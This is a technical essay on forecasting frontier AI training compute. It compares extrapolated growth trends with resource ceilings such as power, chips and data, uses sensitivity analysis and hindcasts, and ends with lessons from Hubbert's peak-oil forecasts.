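| Growth rate | Ceiling of 1e28 FLOP | Ceiling of 2e29 FLOP | Ceiling of 5e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | 2.5 years (January 2028) | 5.0 years (July 2030) | 7.7 years (March 2033) |
| 4.2x a year | 2.1 years (August 2027) | 4.2 years (September 2029) | 6.4 years (December 2031) |
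| 5.3x a year | 1.8 years (April 2027) | 3.6 years (February 2029) | 5.5 years (January 2031) |

The growth rate matters more when the ceiling is high, because a small difference in growth has longer to accumulate. It changes the date by 0.7 years at the lowest ceiling and by 2.2 years at the highest.

A government planning for 2030 may care more about the size of the largest training run by then than about the crossing date. The next table gives that size at the end of 2030, assuming that compute follows the trend until it reaches the ceiling and then stops growing.

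| Growth rate | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1e28 FLOP | Ceiling of 2e29 FLOP | Ceiling of 5e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | 3.6e29 | 1e28 | 2e29 | 3.6e29 |
| 4.2x a year | 1.3e30 | 1e28 | 2e29 | 1.3e30 |
| 5.3x a year | 4.8e30 | 1e28 | 2e29 | 4.8e30 |

Without a ceiling, the highest growth rate gives about 14 times as much compute as the lowest. With a ceiling of 2e29 FLOP, the growth rate makes no difference, because all three trends have reached the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5e30 FLOP, none of them has reached it, so only the growth rate matters. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about whether the data window or the power supply matters more and both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

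A grid makes all its cells look equally likely. The dates in the first table run from April 2027 to March 2033, but the earliest requires both the lowest ceiling and the fastest growth, and the latest requires both the highest ceiling and the slowest growth. A grid also leaves out anything the forecaster didn't think to include, such as a growth rate that changes over time.

### Simulating many futures

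To attach probabilities to the dates, a forecaster can resample the past models, fit a growth rate to them, draw a ceiling from a range of plausible values and calculate the crossing date. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of dates.

Suppose the outer values in the grid span 90% ranges for growth and headroom, and the logarithms of the two are independent and normally distributed. The 90% interval for the crossing date is then 2.0 to 6.6 years after mid-2025 (mid-2027 to early 2032). This is narrower than the grid's full range because growth and headroom rarely both take extreme values.

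The result still depends on assumptions that no data can supply. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* uses a simulation to extrapolate training compute from 2022 to 2080. It bootstraps the growth rate of the deep learning era, when compute doubled about every six months, and assumes that growth will eventually return to the older pace of doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI had to choose when this slowdown would happen.

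Epoch AI considered three scenarios, based on Ryan Carey's earlier analysis of how long spending could keep up. If computing costs took 12 years to fall tenfold, fast growth would last another 8 years. Faster cost reductions and more specialised chips would extend this to 12 or 18 years. Epoch AI weighted these scenarios 75%, 20% and 5%, which it described as best guesses.

Long-run projections depend heavily on when the period of fast growth ends. If growth switched abruptly from the faster pace to the slower one, ending the fast period after 18 years instead of 8 would multiply compute in 2040 by 2^14, or about 16,000. Epoch AI used a gradual transition instead. In its median projection, compute grows about 3.6x a year from 2025 to 2030, 2.4x in the 2030s and 1.9x in the 2040s.

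The definition of the end date is also less clear than it seems. Epoch AI says that the weight on the faster growth rate is one half on that date. The formula it gives is

weight = exp(−(years since 2022)² / (2 × (years until the end date)²))

which equals 61% on the end date and doesn't fall to one half until 18% later. For the 8-year scenario, that means 9.4 years.

Epoch AI ran 10,000 paths. Running more would reduce the random error in the calculation but wouldn't help determine whether 8 years deserves a weight of 75%. Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions, and published the code so that readers could change the weights.

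### Dividing the variance among the inputs

A simulation shows how uncertain the date is, but not which input is responsible. For the crossing date, a short calculation gives a good approximation. Let L be the logarithm of headroom and r the logarithm of the growth rate, so that t = L / r. If the two are independent and their standard deviations are σL and σr, then

variance of t ≈ (σL / r)² + (L × σr / r²)²

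The terms are the contributions of the ceiling and the growth rate. This method, first-order error propagation, treats the formula as a straight line near the central case.

The ceiling accounts for about 90% of the variance in the crossing date. This estimate treats the ranges of L and r below as 90% ranges of normal distributions, which span 3.29 standard deviations. The ceilings in the grid give headroom of 20 to 10,000, so L, the natural log of headroom, runs from 3.00 to 9.21 and σL is 1.89. The growth rate r runs from 1.19 to 1.67, so σr is 0.144. At the central values of L = 5.99 and r = 1.435, the ceiling contributes 1.73 to the variance and the growth rate contributes 0.18.

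Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, do the same job without assuming a straight line. An input's first-order index is

S = Var(E[t | input]) / Var(t)

The numerator is how much the average date varies as this input changes, with all the others averaged out. Its total index also includes interactions, meaning effects that depend on the value of another input:

T = E[Var(t | all other inputs)] / Var(t)

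For the grid, the first-order indices are about 90% for the ceiling and 9% for the growth rate. The remaining 1% comes from their interaction. Both total indices include this interaction, so they are 91% and 10% and add up to 101%. *Modeling late-time sensitivity to initial conditions in Boussinesq Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2025), a fluid-dynamics paper, describes this double counting.

Forecasters can also use total indices to simplify a large model. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), they can safely fix an input with a small total index at any reasonable value. The tutorial *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that the usual way to estimate both indices takes (d + 2) × n model runs, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of random samples. With 20 inputs and 10,000 samples,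 that is 220,000 runs, which is quick for a formula but slow for a detailed economic simulation.

The split depends on the ranges assumed for the two inputs. If forecasters knew the ceiling to within a tenfold range instead of a 500-fold one, the ceiling's share of the variance would fall to 58%. If they estimated growth only from notable models since February 2022, with the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, the ceiling's share would fall to about 36%, although the straight-line approximation is poor for such a wide range. The choice of data window therefore affects how much that choice appears to matter. In a projection of compute at the end of 2030 without a ceiling, the growth rate accounts for all the variance that these two inputs cause.

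### When the limit is also growing

The grid assumes fixed ceilings, but suppliers keep building power plants and chip factories. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and the limit by a factor of h, the time until they meet depends on the ratio of the two rates:

t = ln(headroom) / ln(g / h)

If g is only slightly larger than h, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes in either rate move the date a lot. If h is equal to or larger than g, compute never reaches the limit.

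In a preview version of *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI assumed that developers wouldn't train for longer than a year. It estimated that frontier compute has grown 4.8x a year (90% interval 4.1x to 5.6x), while the compute the same clusters could deliver in a full year has grown 3.2x a year (2.3x to 4.3x). Frontier compute has grown faster because training runs have also become longer. Both rates are provisional because Epoch AI's official page on training duration doesn't include them.

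A 100-day run in early 2025 had headroom of 3.65 before reaching a full year. The table shows how long this would last.

| Growth of frontier compute | Limit grows 2.3x a year | Limit grows 3.2x a year | Limit grows 4.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x a year | 2.2 years | 5.2 years | never |
| 4.8x a year | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 11.8 years |
| 5.6x a year | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 4.9 years |

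The two intervals overlap between 4.1x and 4.3x, so some draws never cross. If the growth rates were independent, this would happen in about 3% of draws, and another few percent would cross only after decades. The mean, variance and Sobol indices of the crossing date would then be meaningless. Leaving out the draws that never cross would make the limit seem closer than it is.

Epoch AI's simulation projected that training runs will reach a year in length in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. This interval is much narrower than independent draws of the two growth rates would give, probably because Epoch AI fitted both trends to overlapping sets of models. If a bootstrap sample includes fast-growing clusters, both growth rates rise and their ratio changes less. This is a good reason to resample the models rather than draw each rate separately. But the overview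 on the same preview page gives a range of 2026 to 2036 for the same event, so the narrow interval clearly leaves out some of the uncertainty.

Changing the limit also moves the date. Allowing three-year runs triples the headroom, which adds ln 3 / ln(4.8 / 3.2), or 2.7 years. The date in Epoch AI's simulation similarly moved to 2031, with an 80% interval of 2028 to 2039. The official page instead uses the 8.6-month limit and gives May 2027. Epoch AI sampled the trend and the limit together for that calculation, which is better than treating the limit as known.

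When two trends may never cross, forecasters can report the probability that they will have crossed by a given year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for solar panels and a hypothetical competitor that initially cost a third as much but wasn't getting cheaper. With solar costs falling about 10% a year, the probability that solar was cheaper reached 50% after 11 years. Greater uncertainty about the competitor's cost made this probability rise more gradually but didn't change when it reached 50%.

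For the 100-day run with independent growth rates, this method gives a 50% chance that runs reach a full year by spring 2028, 75% by early 2030 and 90% by early 2035. The probability levels off at about 97%, leaving about a 3% chance that runs never reach that limit.

### Correlated inputs and several limits at once

The variance calculation assumed that growth and the ceiling were independent, but an investment boom would probably raise both. Faster growth brings the crossing forward and a higher ceiling postpones it, so the effects partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the 90% interval for the crossing date from about ±2.3 years to ±1.9, while a correlation of −0.5 widens it to ±2.6. If the inputs are correlated, there is also no unique way to divide the variance between them, because some of it depends on both inputs together.

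Limits can be correlated because they depend on the same assumptions, such as how much of the supply one company gets. Epoch AI also assumed throughout its 2030 analysis that training runs last two to nine months. If competition kept runs to three months, the power, chip and latency limits would all fall.

Limits from different papers may not share these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the largest efficient run with present technology at about 2e28 FLOP, for runs of at most three months. The 2030 analysis gives a latency limit of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 150 times as high. It assumes runs three times as long, but by the scaling rules for latency this accounts for only a factor of 5 to 9, so the two estimates must also differ in other assumptions about hardware and training. A forecaster who simply takes the lower estimate also adopts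 its assumptions about run length, hardware and training.

Correlation between the limits affects the overall ceiling because training compute can't exceed the smallest limit. The table shows this ceiling in two extreme cases, assuming that Epoch AI's published ranges for power, chips, data and latency are all 80% intervals of lognormal distributions.

| Relationship between the four limits | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
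|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 6e29 FLOP |
| Perfectly correlated | 2e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | 2e30 FLOP |

With perfect correlation, power is the tightest limit at each of these percentiles, so the other limits don't change the result. With independent limits, a large power supply often can't be fully used because chips or data run short. This halves the median ceiling, which brings the crossing date forward by about six months at growth of 4.2x a year. The 90th percentile falls more, by a factor of three. Correlation therefore matters most for estimating how likely very large runs are.

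Forecasters can also link inputs by checking whether a whole scenario is consistent. Epoch AI added up the power needed for all the models in its projections of model counts and found the 2030 totals unreasonably high in two scenarios. It then cut the assumed cost of the largest cluster by a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The median figure therefore includes a judgement about power, although it looks like an extrapolated trend.

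### Narrow intervals and competing specifications

A specification is the set of choices a forecaster makes before fitting a curve, such as which data window to use, how to treat outliers and what shape the curve should have. A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty within one specification, so it can be narrow even when other specifications produce very different estimates.

Training compute for frontier models has grown by an estimated 5.3x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. Across that interval, the date when compute would reach a ceiling of 2e29 FLOP varies by only four months. The choice of specification changes the date more, since the specifications that give 3.3x and 5.3x a year produce dates 17 months apart. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an 80% interval of October 2016 to August 2019 in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

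To include both kinds of uncertainty, a forecaster can use the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within specifications + variance between their averages

If the ceiling is fixed at 2e29 FLOP and the three growth estimates in the grid get equal weight, about three-quarters of the variance in the crossing date comes from differences between the estimates. The rest comes from the bootstrap uncertainty within each one. Any single bootstrap would therefore miss most of the uncertainty about growth. The weights are a matter of judgement, so it helps to publish the separate results as well as the combined one.

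Averaging competing estimates before running a simulation can completely hide their disagreement. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) combined two estimates of annual growth in the total compute used for AI. Past training runs gave 6.3x, while a resource-based forecast by Romeo Dean gave 3.4x. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they called subjective, and used the weighted average of 4.1x.

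Kumar and Manning's simulation varied this rate with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 90% of draws fall between 3.3x and 4.9x. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations away, so the simulation almost never draws it. But over four years, growth of 6.3x produces 12 times as much compute as growth of 3.4x. Kumar and Manning show results for other weights in an appendix. A simulation could preserve the disagreement between the two rates by using 3.4x in three-quarters of its runs and 6.3x in the rest.

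Statistical tests may not settle which specification is right. To project the number of notable models released each year, Epoch AI compared a straight line with an exponential. The Bayesian information criterion favoured the straight line by 12 points on data from 2010 to 2024, but favoured the exponential by 12 points on data from 2000 to 2024. A 12-point gap counts as strong evidence. The straight line gives 68 models in 2030 and the exponential gives 162.

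Changing the specification can also produce an interval that doesn't overlap the original one. In an interactive model for forecasting transformative AI, Epoch AI originally assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow 34% to 91% a year (80% interval). In October 2023 it raised this to 146% to 246%, because it now used the trend among all significant training runs instead of only the very largest.

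That model also limits spending to an uncertain share of world output, between 0.0137% and 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Starting from $61 million in 2023, spending would reach $16 billion in about 11 years at the midpoint of the old growth range, and in about five years at the midpoint of the new one. The technical appendix still lists the old growth rate, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get the slower trend.

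Some choices don't matter, such as how many of the largest models count as the frontier. Epoch AI found that this choice also makes little difference to the estimated growth in chips and training time. Showing that a choice doesn't matter is useful too, because forecasters can stop arguing about it.

### Forecasting from dates in the past

A hindcast compares a method's forecasts with what happened, whereas all the tests above compare assumptions with each other. The forecaster picks a cutoff date, fits the method only to earlier data, forecasts the following years and records the errors, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. The results can show how large the errors are and whether 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time.

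Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year brings an average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes,

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

where K is the estimated typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and τ² / m comes from error in the estimated trend. The fraction (m − 1) / (m − 3) allows for error in estimating K.

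For a forecast five years ahead, the typical error falls from 4.5K to 2.8K when the window grows from 5 yearly changes to 15. Even an infinitely long window would leave an error of 2.2K, because future shocks remain unpredictable. Fitting a straight line and bootstrapping it leaves out these accumulating shocks. If they typically moved training compute by about 35% in a year (K = 0.3), then in the central case they would add as much uncertainty to the crossing date as the growth rate does, and the ceiling's share of the variance would fall from 91% to 83%.

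Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula fitted well once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. Longer data windows gave better forecasts, at least up to windows of 16 years. This supports long windows in general, but training compute has had clear breaks in its trend, and the technologies they studied mostly improved far more slowly than compute has grown.

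Many of the forecasts also use overlapping years, so they are not fully independent. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial datasets with the same structure and repeated the hindcasts on them. They excluded 13 other technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, so the results provide little evidence about how likely a promising trend is to fail altogether. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

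There is far less data for hindcasting AI forecasts. Epoch AI's projections of model counts for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four compute thresholds when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. But for these tests Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware, so the results support the trend extrapolation more than the resource-based part of the projection for 2030.

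Kumar and Manning used their model to reproduce 24 counts of AI models from 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted parts of the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which weakens the test because those data include the years it covers. In four of the 24 cases, the actual count and both ends of the interval were zero. A good 90% interval should also miss about one time in ten, so a perfect record may mean that the intervals are too wide.

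The 2022 simulation in *Projecting compute trends* offers a test with no such overlap. It projected that the largest run in 2025 would use 8e25 FLOP, with a range of 2e25 to 1.4e26. At the start of that year, the largest known runs were around 5e25 FLOP, inside the range. Grok 3 passed 1e26 in February, and by July Grok 4 had reached 5e26, more than three times the upper bound. One developer's decision to build a very large cluster was enough to change the result of the test. Grok 4 also reached the simulation's lower bound for 2030 five years early.

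Hindcasts can also compare forecasting methods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) divided AI models into four groups by release date. It fitted curves to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. Across six benchmarks, training compute predicted scores better than release date did, and a combined score from other benchmarks did better than either. These results help turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of capability, but a forecaster using the combined score would first need to predict it.

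A fair hindcast should also use the data as they were at the time. Researchers have since added older models to Epoch AI's database, so removing everything released after 2020 from today's version leaves more complete data than any forecaster had in 2020. This probably makes the method look better than it was.

Hindcasts can test growth rates and estimates of chip or power supply, but they can't yet test the ceilings in the grid, because no known training run has come close to even the lowest of them.

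## Reconciling curve fits with resource estimates

Hindcasts can't yet show whether forecasters should trust curve fits or resource estimates. When the two methods disagree, most of the gap often comes from one or two assumptions. Forecasters can find these assumptions by expressing both projections in the same terms.

### Why trust the trend?

Since 2010 developers have repeatedly needed more chips, larger data centres and bigger budgets than anyone had used before, and they have found them. The trend in training compute already includes the time they spent overcoming those obstacles, so a forecaster who lowers the trend because of today's obstacles may be counting obstacles twice. If a shortage raises the price of chips or electricity, more companies will also build factories and power plants.

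Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* uses extrapolation as its baseline. It looks at recent growth, investigates the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. It then examines investment, data, power, chips and communication delays, and finds that none would clearly stop the trend before 2030. The argument uses resource estimates only to check for a clear obstacle that would justify abandoning the trend.

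The trend is less likely to clear all five obstacles than any one of them. If it had a 90% chance of clearing each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 59% chance of clearing all five. The argument is also partly circular. Investment pays for compute, compute improves the models, and the prospect of better models attracts investment. This cycle can sustain exponential growth for a long time, but growth slows if any step fails. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty.

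Epoch AI supports extrapolation by noting that the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. But the accuracy of that prediction depends on which trend a forecaster chose, since the data available in 2020 gave growth rates of both 3.2x and 6.9x a year. Spending is better evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection. Investors' response so far is consistent with the argument, though building power plants and chip factories takes longer than increasing spending.

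### Why count resources?

We can't infer a limit from a trend that hasn't yet met it. S-curves with very different maxima look alike in their early years, and the same problem arises when a company grows by taking a larger share of a limited supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's grew about 3x, because OpenAI's share of the world's chips rose. A chart of OpenAI's computing power alone would look the same whether the company used 10% of those chips or 90%, so forecasting its growth also requires counting the world's chips. At 90%, OpenAI couldn't grow 4x for another year if the world's supply grew only 3x.

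Resource counts have a weakness too, because they include only known sources. Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of usable text about thirtyfold within two years, mostly because researchers had found better ways to use web text. Utilities' forecasts left out some of the power that AI companies later generated for themselves. Resource counts are therefore likely to put a limit too low, while trends are likely to miss a real one.

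The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both kinds of evidence. It considers current trends consistent with continued improvement up to 2030, but also finds it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress, or that AI systems will speed it up by contributing to AI research. To get a date or a probability from these scenarios, a forecaster still has to compare the trend directly with the supply of data and energy.

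### Putting both projections in the same terms

Projections that seem to conflict may describe different things, so a comparison should start by matching three features:

- **Quantity.** OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2025, but its computing power more than quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Even computing power has several definitions. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts H100-equivalents by peak speed at 8-bit precision, or at 16-bit for chips that don't support 8-bit. A training run that uses 16-bit numbers gets roughly half the 8-bit speed.
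- **Date.** *AI in 2030* projects training runs of 1e29 FLOP "by 2030". At growth of 4x a year, January and December 2030 differ by almost a factor of four, which is more than the gap between this projection and the 2e29 FLOP ceiling.
- **Share.** A projection may concern the whole world, one company or one training run.

Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate assumes that a single training run can use 26% of US AI power. If the US has half to three-quarters of the world's AI capacity, this is 13% to 20% of the world's. *AI in 2030* puts a typical frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity, so the estimate assumes five to eight times the usual share. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could devote the larger share to one run, but would have to run fewer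 experiments or serve fewer customers.

Once the terms match, the forecaster can replace one side's assumptions with the other's, one at a time, and see which replacement closes the gap. For example, the trend of 4.2x a year from Grok 4 reaches 1.3e30 FLOP by the end of 2030. Under Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions about chips and run length, a run of 2e29 FLOP takes 6 GW, so a run of 1.3e30 FLOP would need about 40 GW, five times the 8 GW projected for a single run in the same analysis.

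| Changed assumption | Power needed for the run | Power available for one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 GW | 8 GW |
| Training compute grows 3.3x a year | 11 GW | 8 GW |
| US has 50 GW for AI instead of 30 GW | 40 GW | 13 GW |
| Run lasts a year instead of seven months | 24 GW | 8 GW |
| Growth of 3.3x and 50 GW for AI | 11 GW | 13 GW |

The growth rate explains most of the gap, and it is 3.3x or 4.2x depending on whether the fit includes the AlphaGo systems, two Go-playing programs from 2017. Two forecasters who appear to disagree about the American power grid may therefore disagree about whether to include those systems.

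In this example, the order of the replacements doesn't matter because each one multiplies the power needed or the power available by a fixed factor. If the calculation includes a subtraction, such as total data-centre power minus other uses, the effect of one change can depend on those made before it. In that case, a forecaster should try several orders and report the range.

### How long can AI developers outgrow the industry?

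The same comparison can test how long the leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty is about how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later estimates for five developers. The table compares them with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to go into operation, or 12 million if they take two.

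| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
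| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

These figures include all the chips each developer uses, regardless of who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use.

The formula for a growing limit, with headroom of 1 / share, gives the time until the developers reach the whole supply. The growth rates for the developers and for the world must both measure computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17x over 2024 and 2025, or 4.1x a year, while the world's grew 3x a year, so OpenAI's share rose. Its electrical power capacity tripled in each of those years, and it planned to triple its spending in 2026. Comparing either of those 3x figures with the world's growth in computing power would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's share was constant.

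The table assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together start with a 25% share. It uses three world growth rates: 3.3x a year since 2022, which Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026; about 3x during 2025; and 2.6x over one year, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave in November 2026.

| Growth of the three developers | World grows 2.6x a year | World grows 3x a year | World grows 3.3x a year |
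|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 9.7 years | never | never |
| 4x a year | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |

If the three developers' use grows 4x a year while total supply grows 3x, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in 4.8 years, reaching the whole supply in autumn 2030. A starting share of 20% would lengthen this to 5.6 years, and 30% would shorten it to 4.2. The 4x rate is measured only for OpenAI, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic has probably grown faster.

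The trend would come under strain well before these dates, because other companies need chips too. World growth is an average of two rates:

world growth = share × developers' growth + (1 − share) × everyone else's growth

When the developers hold 25% of the world's computing power, and theirs grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, everyone else's can still grow 2.7x a year. That rate falls as the developers' share rises. Once they hold two-thirds of the supply, which happens in spring 2029 on this path, everyone else's computing power has to shrink. If the world's grows only 2.6x a year, this happens at a share of 53%, in autumn 2027.

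Including Google DeepMind and Meta's lab makes the limit tighter. The five developers had about 38% of the larger world total at the end of 2025. If all five grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x a year, they would have two-thirds of it by the end of 2027.

When the headroom runs out, the developers' growth has to slow to the industry's rate, unless the industry speeds up. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect growth to stop suddenly in 2029, since even constant spending would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. The two sides of the dispute predict different outcomes for this period. If supply responds strongly to price, the world's growth should rise as the developers' share increases, but if physical limits dominate, the developers' growth should fall while chip prices stay high. Forecasters can test these predictions by tracking the developers' share, the world's growth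 and the price of renting chips.

### Extrapolating economic impact

Spending on AI would have to become a much larger part of the economy for the world's supply to keep up with 4x growth. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that forecasters should extrapolate economic impact directly. He considers when all remote work will be automated, and points out that no benchmark measures progress towards this and that the number of years left depends on which trend one extends. Labour's share of the US economy has barely moved, so extending that trend would put full automation a century or more away.

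Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue, because the company reports it every quarter and sells to most of the industry. He uses the wages that full automation would replace to estimate the revenue it would bring. US workers in jobs that people can do from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. Since the US accounts for about a quarter of world output, multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

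If Nvidia's revenue continued to grow exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He expects something in between, with the growth rate falling about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate is around 20 years, and he puts the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

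He cites the internet industry as a precedent for a slowdown. Its worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. In the 25 years after the dotcom boom ended, inflation-adjusted revenue doubled at most twice.

A simple calculation suggests that the exact slowdown matters for Erdil's conclusion that automation is decades away, though he says it doesn't. Suppose revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year.

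| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |

A mild slowdown therefore adds only a few years. Early data can no more determine the slowdown than the maximum of an S-curve.

Erdil also checks the date with a resource estimate. He assumes that automating all remote work would take at least as much computing power as the human brains now doing it. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, if each brain performs 1e15 operations a second. But his criterion requires only matching the brains, which the same spending would achieve about eight years earlier, with chips improving 1.35x a year per dollar. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain, so this check supports a wide range of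 dates.

Erdil's observation about revenue per chip is easier to test. He calculated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, a figure that had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $30 billion and used 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is also about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. By August their revenue had reached $105 billion. If their computing power had grown at 4x a year, revenue per H100-equivalent had risen by half in under eight months, to about $15,000. However, these are two unusually successful companies, and Erdil's figure covered the whole industry.

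Erdil and people who expect faster change disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development before it has automated most other work. Erdil thinks this unlikely because AI research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, and because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code. He gives about a 10% chance that algorithms will improve ten times as fast, without much additional hardware, for at least a few months within a decade. If that happened, past revenue and chip counts would be poor guides to the pace of change.

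### What happened with oil

Forecasters have argued over curve fits and resource estimates for oil since 1956, when M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted when US production would peak. His model is a logistic curve for the total amount extracted:

yearly production = r × Q × (1 − Q / K)

Here Q is the amount extracted so far, K is the total that people will ever extract, and r is the early growth rate. Production peaks when half of K has been extracted. Hubbert tried totals of 150 and 200 billion barrels for the US, and the larger total put the peak around 1970. US production did peak in 1970, which made the method famous.

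Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* compares it with data up to 2016. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and expected production to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production passed that rate in 1966, and the total extracted passed 1,250 billion barrels in 2011. In 2016 the world produced 35 billion barrels, and output was still rising.

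Hubbert took these totals from resource estimates. According to Towler in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, he had asked two oil-company experts for the estimates but was uncomfortable with the guesswork. He later derived the total by fitting his model to production data instead, but the data barely constrained it. In 1981 Wiorkowski fitted two curve shapes to US production. They fitted equally well, but one implied a total of 445 billion barrels and the other 235 billion. Ten years later, Cleveland and Kaufmann fitted logistic curves with totals from 160 to 250 billion barrels, and the share of variation explained changed only from 98.8% to 99.1%.

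Logistic fits can underestimate total oil production even with more data. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* includes two fits to world data up to 2016, one giving an eventual total of 1,740 billion barrels and the other 1,923 billion. The second curve's typical error in cumulative production is only 20 billion barrels. But the world had already extracted 1,423 billion barrels and had proven reserves of another 1,707 billion, which makes at least 3,130 billion. Both fitted totals are far too low even if the reserve figures, which can be politically sensitive, are somewhat exaggerated.

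The data window also matters for US oil. Production fell for most of the years between 1970 and 2008, as Hubbert's curve would suggest. Then fracking, which releases oil from dense rock, raised production above the 1970 peak. A forecaster whose data ended in 2008 would have had good reason to think the method worked.

Resource estimates also proved too low, because better technology and higher prices made more oil worth extracting. Proven world reserves grew by about 29 billion barrels a year from 1980 to 2016, despite continued production. The number of years they would last at the current rate of production rose too. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, most estimates of total recoverable oil were once around 2 trillion barrels, about twice what the world had produced by then. The 3,130 billion barrels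 known in 2016 were again about twice production to date. On either estimate, the world seemed close to the halfway point and therefore to peak production.

Oil is a poor analogy for AI scaling in two respects. First, burning oil uses it up, whereas a chip can work for years and a power plant can supply many training runs. Second, oil production must eventually fall because oil is finite, but computing capacity can level off and stay there. Training text is the closest equivalent to oil, though developers can reuse it.

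AI is also growing much faster than oil production did, so underestimating supply has less effect on the projected date. The 3,130 billion barrels known by 2016 was 2.5 times Hubbert's assumed total. On a logistic curve with the growth rate fitted to world oil, about 6% a year, raising the total by that factor delays the peak by 15 years. With training compute growing 4x a year, raising a ceiling by the same factor delays the crossing date by eight months. Oil companies had decades to develop deep-water drilling and fracking, but AI companies would have to find new supplies within a few years, and large power plants and chip factories can take that long to build. The history of oil is a good reason to distrust low resource estimates, but it doesn't show that supply will grow in time.

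### Pauses and policy

Politics also affected the oil data. Between 1957 and 1968 the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil industry, kept more than half of Texas's production capacity idle. A curve fitted to that output would have reflected the regulator's quotas as much as the geology, and even a perfect estimate of the oil underground wouldn't have predicted production.

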